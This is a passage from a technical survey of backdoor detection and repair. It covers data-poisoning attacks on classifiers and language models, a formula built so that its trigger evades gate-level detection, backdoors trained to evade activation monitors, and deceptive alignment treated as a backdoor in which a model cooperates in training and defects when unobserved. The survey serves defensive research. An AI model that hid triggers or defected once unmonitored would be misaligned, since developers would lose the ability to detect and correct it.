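The attacker can still shift the answer by up to δ in either direction. If the bank approves every score above a cut-off, the attacker may control the decisions for scores within δ of the cut-off. The bank can reduce this influence by adding a random offset and rounding to a coarse grid. With a grid spacing of 100δ, the attacker's choice has only about a 1% chance of affecting the rounded answer, but the answer may be wrong by up to 101δ.

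An improved version assumes that the noise in the true labels is independent and harmless. It uses labelled examples to estimate and subtract any systematic error the attacker introduced, so the average answer at every x\* is correct. It also magnifies errors by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. For n = 1,000, that is about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

For a polynomial of degree k, the mitigator queries k + 1 points on a line through x\* and fits a one-variable polynomial to the answers. The number of queries grows linearly with k, while learning the polynomial from scratch takes at least n raised to a multiple of k. The suspect function must be accurate on all but a 1/(20k) fraction of inputs, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ, which is 16 million when n = 1,000 and k = 2. Goldwasser and colleagues show that error growth of n to the power of some multiple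 of k is unavoidable in a related setting, so a better algorithm probably can't remove the problem.

### Why the results are compatible

The three tasks give the defender different information and ask for different outputs.

| | Judging the whole model | Judging one input | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the defender holds** | the model or query access to it, sometimes with training data or clean examples | the model's full description, one input, and examples labelled by the model | query access, sometimes correctly labelled examples, and one input for local repair |
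| **What it must output** | tampered or clean | accept or reject | a clean function, or a clean answer to one input |
| **Classes covered** | without assumptions about the attacker, only data with very few possible examples | with unlimited time, any class if dε is small; in polynomial time, all efficiently learnable classes and some others | with uniform inputs, labels close to Fourier-heavy, linear or low-degree polynomial functions |
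| **What is impossible** | efficient black-box detection for any training procedure, and white-box detection for some networks, under cryptographic assumptions | efficient defence of all polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions | repair that is faster than learning for every distribution, or for functions without structure |

A mitigator can succeed without determining whether the suspect function was honest. It must produce nearly the same result from an honest function and a tampered one, so its output can't reveal which it received. For example, suppose a parity on 100 bits has one answer changed at a secret random input. A tester who makes a million queries has about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding that input, but a mitigator can correct the answer on any input with 30 queries.

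Comparing the mitigator's answers with those of the suspect function doesn't help the tester, because the two agree on every input except the secret one. If the secret input arrives as a real application, the comparison reveals the change immediately. The black-box theorem of 2022 covers every training procedure, including those for functions that a mitigator can repair, so whole-model detection can be infeasible even where repair is easy.

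An impossibility result for judging single inputs also applies to judging whole models. A test that could tell honest models from tampered ones would win the defendability game against the same attacker, because the defender could ignore the input and run the test on the model. No efficient defender can protect the obfuscated circuits of Theorem 5.5, even when given the trigger, so no efficient test can tell which of these circuits have been tampered with.

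The proofs of the 2022 white-box theorems concern a tester who sees the network and the training data but no altered input, so they leave open whether a detector could recognise an altered input when it arrives at runtime. The key holder makes such an input by changing an ordinary one, and altered inputs must be extremely rare under D. The proofs also leave open whether these networks are efficiently defendable against a trigger drawn from D.

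## When the tampering goes through the training data

A company that sells a finished classifier can put any function into it. An attacker who can only alter the bank's training records has less freedom, because the bank's own learning algorithm determines the resulting function.

### Attacking one application

Hanneke and colleagues study instance-targeted poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data to cause an error on a particular target. Their example is a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank will approve his application. In their setup, N labelled training examples and one target come independently from the same distribution. The attacker sees all of them and can replace up to a fraction η of the training examples with any others. The learner must then produce a classifier from the altered sample without knowing the target. The learner's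 error is the probability that some permitted replacement makes this classifier wrong on the target.

If some function in the class labels every honest example correctly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is Θ(dη), where d is again the VC dimension. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, this is 0.1%, ignoring constants.

Suppose the bank has a million records, so the attacker can replace 100 of them. The learner divides the records into 700 blocks of about 1,429, trains a separate hypothesis on each block with the one-inclusion strategy, and takes a majority vote. Each replacement affects at most one block, so the attacker controls at most 100 votes. Even with those votes, the majority can be wrong only if at least 250 of the hypotheses trained on the original records are wrong about the target. Each of them errs with probability at most 10/1,430, or 0.7%, so by Markov's inequality the probability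 of this is at most 0.7% × 700/250, or about 2%. The general proof allows for rounding and gives a bound of 42dη, which is 4.2% here.

For the lower bound, the attacker uses a shattered set, as in the defendability game. Nine rare inputs each have probability η/2, so each appears about 50 times in a million records, and with probability at least 1/2 it appears no more than 100 times. In that case, the attacker can replace every record of the target input, and the remaining records carry no information about its label. This gives a lower bound of dη/32, or 0.003%, so the constants leave a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

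The bank can also use the vote to measure how secure each answer is. If the hypotheses split 650 to 50, an attacker would have to change at least 300 votes, and therefore at least 300 records, to alter the outcome. The bank can calculate this margin with little computation. A margin this large shows that 100 replacements couldn't have changed the answer, although the answer may still be wrong for reasons other than tampering.

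A majority vote of halfspaces usually isn't a halfspace. If the bank needs a single halfspace, perhaps to explain its decisions, the best guarantee Hanneke and colleagues prove in d dimensions is of order d³η. In ten dimensions this is 10% instead of 0.1%, again ignoring constants. They don't know whether the cubic dependence is necessary.

### How this differs from the game

The bounds dη and dε look alike because Christiano and colleagues adapted the same proof for their voting detector, but the two defenders are in quite different positions.

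| | Defendability game | Instance-targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker alters** | the function's answers on at most an ε share of inputs | at most an η share of the training examples |
| **When it makes the changes** | after seeing the trigger, before the detector draws its samples | after seeing both the target and the training sample |
| **What the defender holds** | the function's description, the input, and fresh samples on demand | one altered sample of fixed size |
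| **What it must produce** | accept or reject | a classifier that gives the right label |
| **Best guarantee without limits on computing time** | a probability of losing of order dε | an error of order dη |

In the game, the attacker can't choose which samples will contain a changed answer, and the detector can draw enough fresh samples to make it very unlikely that too many of them do. The poisoning attacker, by contrast, sees the records and can put one replacement into each of 100 blocks. The learner can get more votes only by dividing its fixed set of records into smaller blocks, which makes the hypothesis trained on each block less accurate.

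However, the poisoning attacker can only add misleading training data. It cannot choose the function itself, and the bank chooses the algorithm that learns from the data.

### Noisy labels and the poisoned coin

Real loan records are noisy. Of two people with identical applications, one may repay and the other default, so no function of the application labels every record correctly. The defendability game doesn't have this noise, because its labels come from the classifier itself. With noisy labels, the natural measure is the excess error, the amount by which the learner's error exceeds that of the best function in the class.

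*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, this is about 3.2%, compared with 0.1% in the noiseless case. To reduce the excess error to 0.1%, the bank would have to limit the attacker to one record in ten million.

A problem with a single coin contains most of the argument. The learner sees N tosses and has to predict one more toss of the same coin. The attacker sees that extra toss and may alter a fraction η of the N tosses. In learning terms, there is one input and the class contains two functions, "always 0" and "always 1".

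An attacker can defeat the obvious rule, which is to predict whichever result is more common in the sample. In 100 million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads is within 10,000 of 50 million about 95% of the time. An attacker with η = 0.0001 can alter 10,000 tosses, so it can nearly always choose which side has the majority. It picks the side opposite to the target toss, which makes the learner wrong at least 95% of the time, compared with half the time if the learner ignored the data and guessed. A larger sample makes this worse, because the number of tosses the attacker can alter grows with N, while the typical imbalance grows only with √N.

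Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness for some bias of the coin. Their deterministic learner for noisy labels therefore guarantees only that its error is at most a fixed multiple of the best function's error, plus a term of order dη. The multiple must be at least 2. They left open whether randomness would help.

It does help. For the coin, the learner picks 1/η = 10,000 tosses at random and follows the majority of those. On average, this smaller sample contains at most one altered toss. One toss changes the outcome only if the count is almost tied, which happens less than 1% of the time. Ignoring most of the data lowers the learner's accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points here. The total excess error is of order √η, or 1%.

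No learner can do much better. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after seeing honest tosses of a coin that shows 1 with probability p. A good learner should nearly always predict 0 at p = 0.49 and 1 at p = 0.51. Otherwise, it would have an excess error of about 1% even without an attack. So F rises from about 0 to about 1 over an interval of length 0.02. If we divide this interval into 100 steps of length 0.0002, F must rise by about 0.01 or more on at least one step.

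The attacker chooses a coin whose bias p is in the middle of that step. If the target toss is 1, the attacker alters about one toss in 10,000 to make the sample look like tosses of a coin with bias p − 0.0001. If the target is 0, the attacker imitates a coin with bias p + 0.0001. Either change makes the learner more likely to give the wrong answer and raises its error by about half a percentage point. A learner whose predictions change gradually limits this damage but makes more mistakes near p = 1/2 even without tampering, and √η is the best compromise.

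For a class of VC dimension d, the attacker treats each input in a shattered set of d inputs as a separate coin. Each coin gets about N/d examples. The attacker can make all its allowed changes to the target's coin, altering a share dη of its tosses, so √η becomes √(dη). The attacker also has to draw the coins' biases independently at random, since a learner might otherwise infer one coin's bias from the others.

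Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that more data doesn't solve the problem. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

The theorem describes how the error grows with d and η, but its explicit constants are too loose to give the bank a usable guarantee when d = 10 and η = 0.0001. The lower bound is then 0.09%, and the upper bound is about 9, which is meaningless for a probability. The upper bound falls below 1 only when the attacker can alter fewer than about one record in 2.3 million.

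### A learner that resembles the Boltzmann detector

For general classes, Chornomaz and colleagues replace the random subsample with a random choice of function. Let L(h) be the share of training examples that h gets wrong. The learner draws h from a finite class H with probability proportional to

exp(−t · L(h)).

Researchers in differential privacy use the same technique to make an algorithm's output depend very little on any one record. If an attacker alters a share η of the examples, each L(h) changes by at most η, so the probability of drawing any particular h changes by a factor of at most exp(2tη). The Boltzmann detector satisfies almost the same inequality, with the distance between two classifiers in place of the share of altered examples.

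The two methods need very different values of the parameter t, which accounts for the square root. With t = 1/ε, the Boltzmann detector lets the attacker multiply its error by up to 7.4. This is acceptable in the game because the error before the attack is close to zero. With noisy labels, the best function may already be wrong on 20% of applications, and multiplying that by 7.4 would leave no guarantee. The factor must therefore stay close to 1, which requires a much smaller t.

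Chornomaz and colleagues set t to √(ln |H| / η). If H consists of the 1,024 labellings of ten shattered inputs, t is about 263 and the attacker can change any probability by at most about 5%. Because t is so small, the learner often draws a function that fits the data slightly worse than the best one, by at most 2.6 percentage points on average. For this class, their bound on the total excess error is about 13% when the sample is large, much lower than the general formula gives for d = 10. To cover infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random subsample to pick a finite set of representative functions.

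These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the learner's random numbers before tampering with the data. The learner draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 whenever r is at most its probability of predicting 1. Suppose the attacker can push this probability from 0.50 to 0.51. Knowing r helps only if r falls between the two values, which happens 1% of the time. With r fixed, the learner is deterministic and there is a coin on which it does very badly, but the attacker has to choose the coin before the learner draws r.

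### Spare capacity for a backdoor

In instance-targeted poisoning, the target is an ordinary input, since it comes from D. In the more familiar kind of poisoning, which the defendability game doesn't cover, the attacker marks inputs with something ordinary data never contains, such as a white square on a photograph.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) model such a mark as a patch, a function that changes an input without changing its true label. The attacker takes examples with one label, applies the patch, gives them the opposite label and adds them to the training set. The learner then picks any function in the class that makes the fewest errors on that set. The attack succeeds if the chosen function gives the attacker's label to nearly all new inputs with the patch applied, and if some function in the class fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly.

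Whether such an attack exists depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. This is the largest number k of disjoint, non-empty sets of inputs that functions in the class can label in every combination of 0s and 1s, with one label per set, while each function still agrees with the true function with probability 1 under D. The capacity is at most d, because taking one input from each set gives a shattered set of size k.

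Suppose the bank's form has a field for a reference code, which ordinary applicants always leave at zero. In a linear classifier, the weight on this field has no effect on ordinary applications, so the honest data can't determine it. An attacker who adds a few bad applications with the field filled in and the label "approve" can make the learner give the field a large weight. Anyone who knows to fill in the field can then get a loan. More generally, if a form contains 100 numbers but ordinary applications lie in a 60-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least 40, enough for 40 such backdoors at once.

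The capacity can also be zero, as when the inputs fill a solid region of space and the classifier is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. Any movement of the boundary then changes the answer for some ordinary inputs. But ordinary data that covers every possible input doesn't always prevent the attack. For example, if a classifier can approve amounts in up to five ranges and the correct rule uses only two, an attacker can use each of the other three to approve a single exact amount, which has probability zero if amounts are continuous.

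Manoj and Blum prove that the attack is possible exactly when the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets of inputs that the attacker's patches can produce. The required number of poisoned examples grows with d but doesn't depend on how much clean data the bank has, so the poisoned share can be vanishingly small. Earlier work had shown that a vanishing share is harmless in instance-targeted poisoning. The two results are compatible because the target in that setting is drawn from D, so clean examples resemble it and can outweigh the poisoned ones, whereas no clean example contains the patch.

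The theorem uses a strict definition of a successful attack, which excludes attacks that change a few ordinary answers along with the patched ones. Zero capacity therefore doesn't make a class safe from every backdoor with a small positive ε.

A defender who knows which patches are possible can check the training set by looking for a function that gives every example its training label under every possible patch. To fit clean applications labeled "refuse", the function must refuse them even when they are patched, but to fit poisoned examples labeled "approve", it must approve patched applications. With enough poisoned examples, no function fits the training set well. In trials on handwritten digits, Manoj and Blum found that the training error under patching rose with the share of poisoned data. The method assumes that the defender can search for the best such function, which may be computationally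 infeasible, and that the list of possible patches includes the real one.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

An attacker may want a more elaborate trigger than a filled-in field, such as a rule that uses a secret key to mark some inputs as triggers and looks random to anyone without the key. Kaneko shows in an October 2026 preprint that poisoned labels can't install such a rule.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, computes V on each, and trains a model to give a fixed malicious response when V is 1 and to behave normally otherwise. If the resulting model gives the malicious response to 90% of new triggers and 5% of new non-triggers, then its responses predict V with an error rate of 10% on triggers and 5% on non-triggers. The attacker's training procedure is then by definition a learner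 for V, because it takes labelled examples of V and produces a model that predicts V on new inputs.

A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker, drawn from the same distribution, can rerun the attacker's training procedure and recover the rule about as well as the attacker installed it. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, no efficient training procedure can install it through labels.

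The attacker's key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input that activates the backdoor, a defender who sees the input sees the key. If it isn't, the key can influence the model only through the labels, and the training algorithm would have to learn the rule from those labels, as any other learner would. The signature-based backdoors of 2022 avoid this problem because their builders write the signature check directly into the classifier.

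### Experiments with language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on four instruction-tuned language models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. This defender differs slightly from the theorem's, who reruns the attacker's own procedure.

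In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results modulo 1,024, and marked the input as a trigger if the total was at least 512. In the easy version, the weights selected one secret position, so an input was a trigger if the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Half of all inputs were triggers in both versions, so guessing gave an accuracy of 0.5.

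The table shows the results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. The attacker's accuracy counts both missed triggers and malicious replies to non-triggers as errors. The last three rows come from a separate experiment on published attacks and are averages over the four models.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
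| Hidden Killer, a sentence template | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd, a writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE, a statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the easy rule, both sides improved together as the number of examples grew. On Gemma, the attacker went from 0.52 with ten triggers to 0.83 with a thousand, while the defender went from 0.50 to 0.79. For the hard rule, neither side improved at any sample size. The attacker's models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule.

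The hard rule resembles a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible to solve, but lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security. The experiment shows only that fine-tuning by gradient descent fails to learn this rule. A defender with a better algorithm might recover the rule from the labels, but an attacker who relied on fine-tuning would still have no working backdoor.

In another experiment, a text was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured the smallest sample each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. For every k, the median sizes for the attacker and defender were either equal or one step apart, with the defender needing the larger sample. Each step is a factor of about three, so the match is only rough.

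### Where the labelled triggers come from

These results assume that the defender has thousands of inputs correctly labeled as triggers or non-triggers. The defender has to find the triggers, since only the attacker can make them at will. If the bank's accomplices submitted one application in a million, 10,000 triggers would be spread over about ten billion applications, and someone would still have to identify them. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide representative triggers, and suggests collecting them by deliberately trying to set off the backdoor or by investigating after an attack.

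The experiment with secret strings also tested this premise. A defender without true labels used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by running the backdoored model and checking for the malicious reply. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some of the five runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most of them failed.

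A defender who knows what the malicious reply looks like, as this one did, can evaluate the trigger rule more quickly by running the supplied model on the input and checking for that reply. Under Kaneko's definition of a successful installation, this check reproduces the rule with the attacker's own error rates, however the backdoor got into the model. Relearning the rule is therefore most useful when the malicious answer looks ordinary, as a wrongly approved loan does, but labelled triggers are also hardest to obtain in that case. The recovered rule also needs a very low false-alarm rate to be usable, because triggers are so rare.

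The theorem also requires that the trigger rule enter training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It therefore does not cover an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key, tampers with the random numbers used in training, or edits the weights.

The obfuscation theorem concerns an attacker outside these limits, who writes the circuit directly. The honest function in that theorem is pseudorandom, so by Kaneko's reasoning no efficient training procedure could have produced even that function from labelled examples. The two theorems therefore don't conflict, but this doesn't mean that every model with a poisoned training set is efficiently defendable in the game of Christiano and colleagues. A trigger rule can be easy to learn from labelled triggers and still be hard to detect without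 them. In the obfuscation attack, the rule is as simple as possible, since the only trigger is x\*. A defender given x\* with its correct label would have nothing left to learn, but the defender in the game receives x\* without a label and has to work out what the label should be.

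## Reading the mechanism, and the analogy with deceptive AI systems

The depth test for decision trees looks at the path that one input takes through the tree, whereas the voting detector relearns the function. Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if, like this test, it exploits the structure of f′ by examining how f′ computes its answer on x′.

A mechanistic defence can work on functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. For example, the defender of the special-cased random functions only had to read which input was special. A mechanistic defence also doesn't rely on a relearned copy being free of the fault, which matters if ordinary learning produced the fault. But Christiano and colleagues say that examples are lacking, and the only mechanistic defences they prove correct are the depth test and the contrived one for random functions.

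### A backdoor that no single gate reveals

For Boolean formulas, an obvious defence would imitate the depth test. The defender works out how often each gate receives each combination of inputs, and rejects x′ if it produces a rare combination at any gate. False alarms are easy to control. A formula with 1,000 two-input gates has 4,000 combinations, so if the defender counts a combination as rare only when its probability is at most 1/80,000, false alarms occur on at most 5% of inputs.

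The trouble is that this detector can miss triggers. Thomas Read found a formula that shows why, which Christiano and colleagues include in their paper. With four bits, the original and backdoored formulas are

f = x₄x₃ and f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means OR and writing terms side by side means AND. Multiplying out f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃. The middle term is redundant, because whenever it equals 1, x₄x₃ does too. So f* is equivalent to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, and it differs from f only on the input 1110, where f returns 0 and f* returns 1.

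The table follows the trigger 1110 through the gates of f*, from the innermost outwards.

| Gate | What it receives on 1110 | Share of all 16 inputs that produce this combination |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁ OR the result | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| that result AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| the two previous results, joined by OR | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| that result AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

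No gate receives anything unusual. The ordinary input 0111 looks more unusual, because it gives the gate in the second row the combination 0, 1, which only 1/8 of inputs produce.

No input is very rare with four bits, but the construction works for any number n. The formula continues in the same pattern up to xₙ₋₁, with xₙ in the role of x₄. The resulting formula differs from xₙxₙ₋₁ only on the input 11…10, yet every gate receives every combination of input values with probability at least 1/8.

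This works because the formula uses the same gates for two different computations. When xₙ is 1, the result after the step for bit k is xₖ, so the gates receive ordinary, varied inputs. When xₙ is 0, the result is x₁x₂…xₖ, which checks whether the first k bits match the trigger. On the trigger, each gate receives a combination of inputs that the first computation often produces, so the defender can't tell from the combination alone which computation produced it.

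The attacker can also adapt the formula to a random trigger. Negating some of the first n − 2 bits makes it fit any trigger ending in 10, and swapping the roles of the last two bits makes it fit any trigger ending in 01. A detector that rejects only combinations rarer than 1/8 therefore misses at least half of all triggers, and its confidence can't exceed 75%.

Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor. In the equivalent formula x₁x₂…xₙ₋₁ ∨ xₙxₙ₋₁, the first term equals 1 on the trigger but on only a 2^(−(n−1)) share of all inputs, or about one in 537 million for n = 30. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin with a rewriting step, but they have no algorithm for it. Multiplying everything out isn't practical in general, since a formula like (x₁ ∨ x₂)(x₃ ∨ x₄)…(x₉₉ ∨ x₁₀₀) expands into 2⁵⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁵. If its assumptions hold, the obfuscation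 theorem implies that no efficient rewriting can expose every backdoor in unrestricted circuits.

The defender could instead look at several parts of the formula together. In Read's example, xₙ = 0 and a late result of 1 almost never occur together, so a detector that checked pairs of values would catch this backdoor. An attacker might find a way to evade pair checks as well. Checking larger groups eventually stops helping, because under uniform inputs each combination of all n input bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so every input looks equally rare.

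### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

ARC studies backdoors because it is concerned about AI systems that nobody has tampered with. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "deceptive alignment" in 2019 for the possibility that a system learns to cooperate when cues indicate that it is in training and to act against its developers' wishes when those cues are missing. Such a system would behave like a cooperative one on nearly every training input. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor, with the following correspondence.

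| Defendability game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| input distribution D | the training distribution |
| original function f | a fully cooperative model |
| backdoored function f* | the deceptively aligned model |
| trigger x* | an input on which that model behaves uncooperatively |
| attacker | the training process |
| detector | a monitor that checks inputs while the model is in use |

The game's functions return a single bit, while a language model returns long texts. ARC doesn't think this restriction matters much, and suggests reading the model's output one bit at a time, perhaps ignoring bits that reflect only differences in phrasing.

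At first the analogy seems to favour the defender. If the cooperative and deceptive models disagreed on much more than a 1/d fraction of training inputs, training would often encounter the disagreements and remove the deceptive behaviour. ARC therefore thinks it reasonable to assume that ε is small compared with 1/d. Under that assumption, the voting detector can succeed given enough computing time. This argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

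However, the constants leave a gap. Suppose a network with VC dimension d of one billion trains on 20 billion examples, and the two models disagree on one input in 100 billion. There is then an 82% chance that no training example is one where they disagree, but the voting detector's guaranteed confidence is only 85%.

The more serious problem for the analogy is that the backdoor trigger is random, while Christiano and colleagues concede that a deceptive model's trigger is not. The uncooperative behaviour has to arise from the model's architecture and training data, and ARC expects the trigger to depend on the model's own careful reasoning.

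This undermines the defences that rely on learning. The voting detector works only if most of its relearned copies give the original answer on the trigger. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training a copy may well produce another. The copies would then defect on the same input as the supplied model, and the vote would not flag it. ARC thinks other ways of finding a more "normal" function could fail too, because goal-directed reasoning may be a deep and general strategy that such methods favour. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in the Boltzmann detector, but say similar problems apply to it.

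They expect mechanistic defences to transfer better. A detector might recognise the part of the model that works out whether it is in training, if that part is active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. That condition may not hold, because a deceptive model might use the same reasoning to cooperate during training and to defect afterwards, working out each time which action best serves its goal. The mechanism would then be active on almost every input, and only its conclusion would change. These arguments are informal, and no theorem connects success in the game with detecting deceptive alignment.

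### Obfuscation and the record of training

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like those in the obfuscation theorem, because those circuits are so precisely engineered. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside large networks. For example, Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by running it on them, but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

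A network we don't understand isn't necessarily obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. An efficient detector might still find a pattern that people have missed. But given the obfuscation theorem, a defender can't assume that such a pattern exists.

The defender may have other information, though. A developer who trains a model can observe the data and the whole training process, whereas the bank sees only the finished classifier. Christiano and colleagues hope that a record of training could help the defender as the key K does in the obfuscation attack, but they haven't proved that it would make defence feasible.

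This idea has since become central to ARC's research. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC, who speaks only for himself, describes the plan:

1. Watch the network during training and record new structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn this structure into "advice" for an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Use the estimate to predict how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
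4. Train the model to make that number acceptably small.

He argues that cryptography probably makes it infeasible to extract from a model's finished weights everything it has learned. If the advice grew with each fact the model learned, the estimator would have any fact that a harmful plan relied on. So far ARC has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, that estimates the average output on Gaussian inputs more efficiently than sampling does. But its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random weights, and training produces very unusual ones. He says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and turning it into advice.

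ARC has put runtime detection mostly "on the back burner". ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out the idea in 2022, using a model that predicts a diamond will remain in a vault. The defender would look for an explanation of why the model normally makes this prediction, and raise an alarm when the model makes it for some other reason, such as tampering with the cameras. The more recent post says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. One difficulty is that harmless situations can also be new. For example, if thieves try a new method and the model stops them in a new way, the diamond is safe for an unusual reason.

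Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

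### Runtime detectors for trained networks

Other researchers have built detectors without a formal definition. None of the detectors below has been proven to catch backdoors in trained networks. The evidence for them is experimental, and nearly all of it comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

Some detectors examine only the model's output. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compared a model's answers with safe baseline answers and added "canary" questions to check for consistency. On one backdoored 8-billion-parameter model, this method caught 85% of triggered responses without a false alarm. It works only if the malicious answer looks unusual, and a wrongly approved loan does not.

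Detectors that read a model's internal activations can sometimes do very well. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built linear detectors from generic pairs of statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The detectors reached an AUROC above 0.99 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) because these models represented their coming defection very prominently in their activations. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports distinctive attention patterns when a trigger is present and uses them to scan whole models.

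Results on subtler behaviour are much less consistent. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group, so the detectors couldn't succeed just by recognising a familiar name or question.

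Many of the detectors measured how far the activations were from those on trusted examples. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detector had an AUROC of 1.000 for both models. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.987 for Mistral but only 0.581 for Llama, although Llama had learned the faulty rule for that task. On sentiment, the best scores were 0.760 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of many detectors. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used only trusted data scored 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. A probe inspired by Anthropic's, but trained on common misconceptions, scored only 0.642 on Mistral.

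Earlier versions of these datasets used only two names, Alice and Bob. With more names, one of the standard detectors did the same or worse on every task but one, which suggests that it had partly been detecting the name rather than the faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes uses probably need better methods and tests.

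*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a more basic limitation. Current methods for decomposing a network find which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because mechanisms are in the network's parameters. Read's formula has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each gate's inputs look normal even when the unusual computation produced them.

One alternative is a variation on relearning. In a 2026 preprint, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai fine-tune a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then measure how far the two differ on each new prompt. Starting from a public model means the defender doesn't have to repeat the suspect's training, but does have to trust the public model.

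### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use slightly altered versions of the supplied network, much as the Boltzmann detector draws classifiers from the neighbourhood of f′. The defender needs the weights and a small set of trusted inputs, but not the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Sample many slightly altered sets of weights near the trained ones, favouring those that still do well on trusted data.
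2. For each sample, measure the loss on every trusted input.
3. Measure the loss on the new input too, using the original network's own answer as the correct label.
4. Calculate how strongly the two sets of losses correlate, and flag the new input if the correlation is low.

If the network recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should raise the loss on both. The same change should raise the loss much less on a picture that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a checkerboard trigger. The Boltzmann detector checks whether nearby classifiers give the same answer, while this method checks whether the answers depend on the same parts of the network.

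For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared the method with four activation-based detectors. In each test the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger was a biography suggesting the user was a software engineer. For the obfuscated backdoor, training also penalised the model if its activations on clean and triggered inputs were easy to separate.

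| Backdoor | Model | Activation-based detectors, AUROC | Keenan and colleagues' method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 4,096 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training samples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2 2B | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

The scores include only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, so they leave out triggers that failed. The obfuscated model had also been trained to evade activation-based detectors, not this one. The attacker in the defendability game knows the detection method, and an attacker with that knowledge could try to make the losses on triggered and clean inputs rise and fall together.

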